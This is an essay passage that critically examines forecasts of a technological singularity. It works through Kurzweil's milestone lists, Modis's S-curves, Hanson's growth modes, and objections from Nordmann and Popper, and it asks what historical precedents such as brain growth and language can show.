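Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere but argued that the same rate of growth can matter far more at a higher level. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 20 million, which looked the same on a logarithmic chart but had much larger consequences. This is a good answer to Kelly, but it requires some way of knowing which level of technology will transform society,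 and a list of past milestones doesn't provide one.

### Modis and the fifteen lists

Kurzweil defended his choice of milestones by combining fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined points followed the same line, but in a thicker band. This is fair evidence that the line does not depend on Kurzweil's taste.

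The lists came from two articles by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who objected to how Kurzweil had used them. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that he had collected 14 lists, two of which were not independent. One had arrived without dates, which he added himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. The remaining twelve lists had strongly influenced both. Another list came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Kurzweil reached fifteen by counting Modis's average of 13 of the lists as if it were a separate source.

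Only Sagan's list came with dates and covered the whole period. Most of the others came from specialists who covered part of it, and combining such lists can produce the line even when none of them shows acceleration. Suppose a geologist names ten evenly spaced events from the last 4 billion years, an anthropologist ten from the last 5 million, and a historian ten from the last 5,000. The gaps between events are then 400 million, 500,000 and 500 years. On Kurzweil's axes, the three groups of points step down towards the present much as his milestones do. The people who made the real lists also lived at about the same time, so they would share any bias towards recent events. Lists written in 1500 or 1800 would be a better check.

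Modis thinks that real growth follows an S-curve, in which the rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains. The amount at time t is

M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where M is the final ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. An S-curve looks exponential at first. When it has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher, so a trend may look explosive when it has less than an eightfold increase left.

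Modis has had trouble predicting where growth will level off, though. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion, and by 2023 Apple was selling one with 92 billion, about 30 times as many. Another of his examples, American oil production, followed an S-curve closely for over a century, but then shale drilling more than doubled annual output between 2008 and 2019. Kurzweil's usual answer to S-curves is that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, which is roughly what happened with oil. Modis replies that a series of S-curves forms part of a larger one, which must level off too. That is surely true eventually, but it can't be used to predict when growth will slow.

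Modis also proposed a test. He calculated that if milestones kept arriving at an exponentially growing rate, 2025 alone would bring more of them than the whole twentieth century. His combined list has about three for that century: modern physics, a cluster that includes the transistor and the structure of DNA, and the internet. AI developers had a busy 2025, but few people would say the year contained four events of that size.

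### Hanson's growth modes

World output, the value of everything people produce in a year, doesn't depend on anyone's choice of great events. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) found that he could describe estimates of world output covering two million years as three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes. The figures in the table come from a May 2000 draft, in which he fitted the model to 54 estimates.

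| Mode | Time for output to double | When the mode became dominant | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | No earlier output to compare |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times as fast |

The actual economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His model explains the difference by treating the change from farming to industry as slow and still incomplete. It combines an old mode of size x with a new one of size y as

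(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the two add up. A larger a makes the change more sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggests that farmers competed with foragers for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other grow.

If the next change of growth mode brought a similar jump in speed, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode could appear within a century. The evidence is weak because three modes include only two changes. If every change multiplies the speed of growth by a random factor from the same distribution, the third factor is equally likely to be the largest, the middle or the smallest of the three. It therefore has a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first two.

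The forecast also depends on how Hanson joins the modes. When he simply added four of them, the next doubling time ranged from under three weeks to four years. His preferred version gave a narrower range, measured in weeks, but implied that the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. For the period before 10,000 BC, he had only two population estimates, which he converted to output by assuming that people lived near subsistence. He later called the data on the animal, foraging and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias.

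Other researchers have fitted a single smooth curve on which growth speeds up continuously. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a day when about 8.3 billion people were alive. Hanson's best curve of this kind for output reached infinity in 2004. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling time of world output fell from 1,000 years in the first millennium to 15 years by 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

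A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* notes that separate growth modes can lead to a singularity too. If the pattern continued after a mode in which output doubled every few weeks, another mode might follow within days and double output in seconds. Physical limits would have to end the pattern at some point, but the two past changes between modes can't show whether that would happen before or after a fourth mode.

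Hanson's work shows that growth rates have risen by large factors before, so it would be wrong to assume that today's rate is permanent. But even if he is right about a fourth growth mode, factories could double output by making more of what people already know how to make, without any new understanding or any change in human biology.

### Nordmann's grandmother

People can also check Kurzweil's claim against their own experience. He reckoned that the pace of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, and that the twentieth century achieved only about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He expected another 20 years' worth by 2014 and a further 20 by 2021. By his account, the first two decades of this century should have brought roughly twice as much progress as the whole of the last one.

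The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that change has slowed down. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compares his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. During her lifetime, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. For his own lifetime, Nordmann, born in 1956, lists mainly information technology and the contraceptive pill. He also watched people walk on the Moon, "with little to come of it".

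The comparison has a flaw that Nordmann doesn't mention. He was about 52 when he wrote, while his grandmother's list covers some eighty years. At 52 she would have been living in the 1930s, before nuclear power, electronic computers and the general use of antibiotics. Nordmann has since had time to see the spread of smartphones and of software that can hold a conversation.

Nordmann's list is also as selective as Kurzweil's. One reader who expected to agree with him started a list of his own and ended up with dozens of changes since about 1957, from heart pacemakers to satellite navigation. Child mortality is a better measure because nobody has to decide which inventions count, but even then the result can depend on whether we compare percentages or lives saved. In the United States, deaths in the first year of life fell from 26 per thousand births in 1960 to 5.4 in 2020. That is another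 drop of about 80%, but it saved only 21 babies per thousand, far fewer than the earlier improvement.

Neither answer comes close to what Kurzweil's estimate requires, and it is hard to think of any broad measure of daily life that changed twice as much between 2000 and 2021 as in the previous century. He could reply that his rule applies mainly to information technology. But then the chart would not illustrate the rule, because it includes farming and the steam engine.

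Nordmann also describes a trend that people extended too far. Between 2002 and 2006, the speed at which people could send signals from their brains to a computer rose from 2 to 40 bits a minute. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. In 2025 the speech implant tested at Davis was still much slower than ordinary speech. Nordmann was right about the schedule, though the devices have improved more than his tone suggests.

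### Popper on predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper objected to predicting history from supposed laws of development, a practice he called historicism. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone applies this criticism to Kurzweil and complains that futurists present personal predictions as science.

Popper's main argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is that no scientific method can predict the future course of history. He reasons that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that no scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He thought this also applied to machines, since no machine could work out its own future results before reaching them.

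Popper's argument is a stronger objection to detailed promises of new understanding than to Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and someone might similarly predict that computers will be ten times cheaper without knowing how engineers will do it. But nobody can say what a superintelligence would discover, or whether people would be able to understand it.

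Even those forecasts depend on trends, which Popper distinguished from laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and he noted that a centuries-old trend can change within a decade. This is also a problem for Modis, who was just as confident that growth would slow.

### If the thinker changes

Defenders of the singularity reply to these comparisons that writing, printing and scientific instruments gave people better tools but left their minds much as before, whereas a singularity would change the mind itself. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as those of today and working a thousand times as fast. They would use some of their ability to become more intelligent, because their intelligence would be "no longer of fixed capacity". On this view, the slow progress of ordinary minds over centuries is a poor guide to what such scientists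 could do.

This reply weakens the case against the singularity a good deal. For example, the finding that learning the Vai script did not improve general reasoning is poor evidence about a person with twice the working memory. But the reply also weakens the case for the singularity. People with much the same brains produced everything on Kurzweil's chart since farming, so anyone who dismisses that period as irrelevant can't also use its acceleration as evidence.

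The reply also assumes that people can start the process. Kelly points out that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but still can't make a mind more intelligent than its own. Perhaps people can only imagine better minds, or can only build minds as good as their own. For the process to run away, they must build a mind that can build a better one in turn. Kurzweil answers that a few small genetic changes gave humans larger brains and a more useful thumb, which let them make technology, and that people are already simulating parts of the brain. This makes it plausible that people can do what chimpanzees can't, but it doesn't show that each new mind could improve on itself.

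### Larger brains and language

If only a change in the thinker counts, there are very few precedents. The clearest is the growth of our ancestors' brains, which roughly tripled in size over about three million years. As in Walker's ape analogy, this is good evidence that a change in the brain can bring new understanding.

Human evolution is weak evidence that greater intelligence brings results quickly. People made broadly the same kind of stone handaxe for well over a million years while their brains kept growing. By about 300,000 years ago some people had brains as large as ours, but nobody farmed until about 12,000 years ago. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and never farmed. Hanson estimates that world output grew by less than 0.01% per generation when people were foragers. Machines may bring results faster than evolution and small populations did, but the human precedent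 is not evidence that they will.

Language may also have changed the human mind. Kelly calls it "a singularity of sorts" and suggests that the people who acquired it noticed nothing unusual. He jokes about a man at a campfire who announces that everyone is talking, while the others ask whether he has finished his bone. His point is fair, since a change that looks abrupt in hindsight can take so many generations that nobody experiences it as a break.

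Speech leaves no fossils, and estimates of when language began range from less than 100,000 years ago to more than 500,000, so researchers can't measure how soon anything else followed. But they can study what happens when living people acquire a richer language. Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s, after a new school brought them together. In a study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested whether signers could predict the actions of someone with a false belief, such as a boy who doesn't know that his brother has moved a toy. The older signers, though adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing, and they did much worse than younger ones. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and did better.

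The groups were very small, and something besides learning the signs may also have helped. Still, the result is closer to a change in the thinker than anything the Vai study found. But it differs from what advocates of the singularity expect, because the signers gained an ability nearly all other adults already had.

Larger brains and language developed in the same line of ancestors and probably affected each other, so they may count as one precedent. A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or how long it takes. This case is also biased, because only a species that had been through such a change could ask how likely it was. If Deutsch is right that our ancestors crossed a threshold that no mind can cross twice, the precedent could never be repeated.

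### Making a fair comparison

A comparison with the past is more useful if whoever makes it chooses the outcome to look for before choosing the cases. Otherwise each case can count as a precedent for a different reason: printing because cities grew, the telescope because astronomers measured the distance to a star, and dairying because human genes changed. A reasonable sign of new understanding would be that people can solve new problems without the tool, and a reasonable sign of a biological next stage would be lasting genetic change.

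The comparison should also include technologies that disappointed people. In 1922 Thomas Edison expected films to replace most school textbooks within a few years. Perone quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who remembers promises of domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars. Passenger aircraft grew faster for half a century, until Concorde entered service in 1976 at more than twice the speed of sound. Since 2003, every airline passenger has flown below the speed of sound. To estimate how often such hopes come true, a historian would have to start with predictions made at the time, rather than with the inventions that became famous.

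Finally, the old case and the new one should work by the same mechanism. Dairying changed human genes by affecting who survived and had children, so AI would be comparable only if it did the same. Printing helped Brahe by letting him compare rival tables. AI might help people in a similar way if it set out competing explanations, but not if it gave a single answer. Kurzweil names a mechanism in which better tools help to build still better ones. Researchers can look for it directly in AI laboratories, without a list of dates going back to the origin of life.
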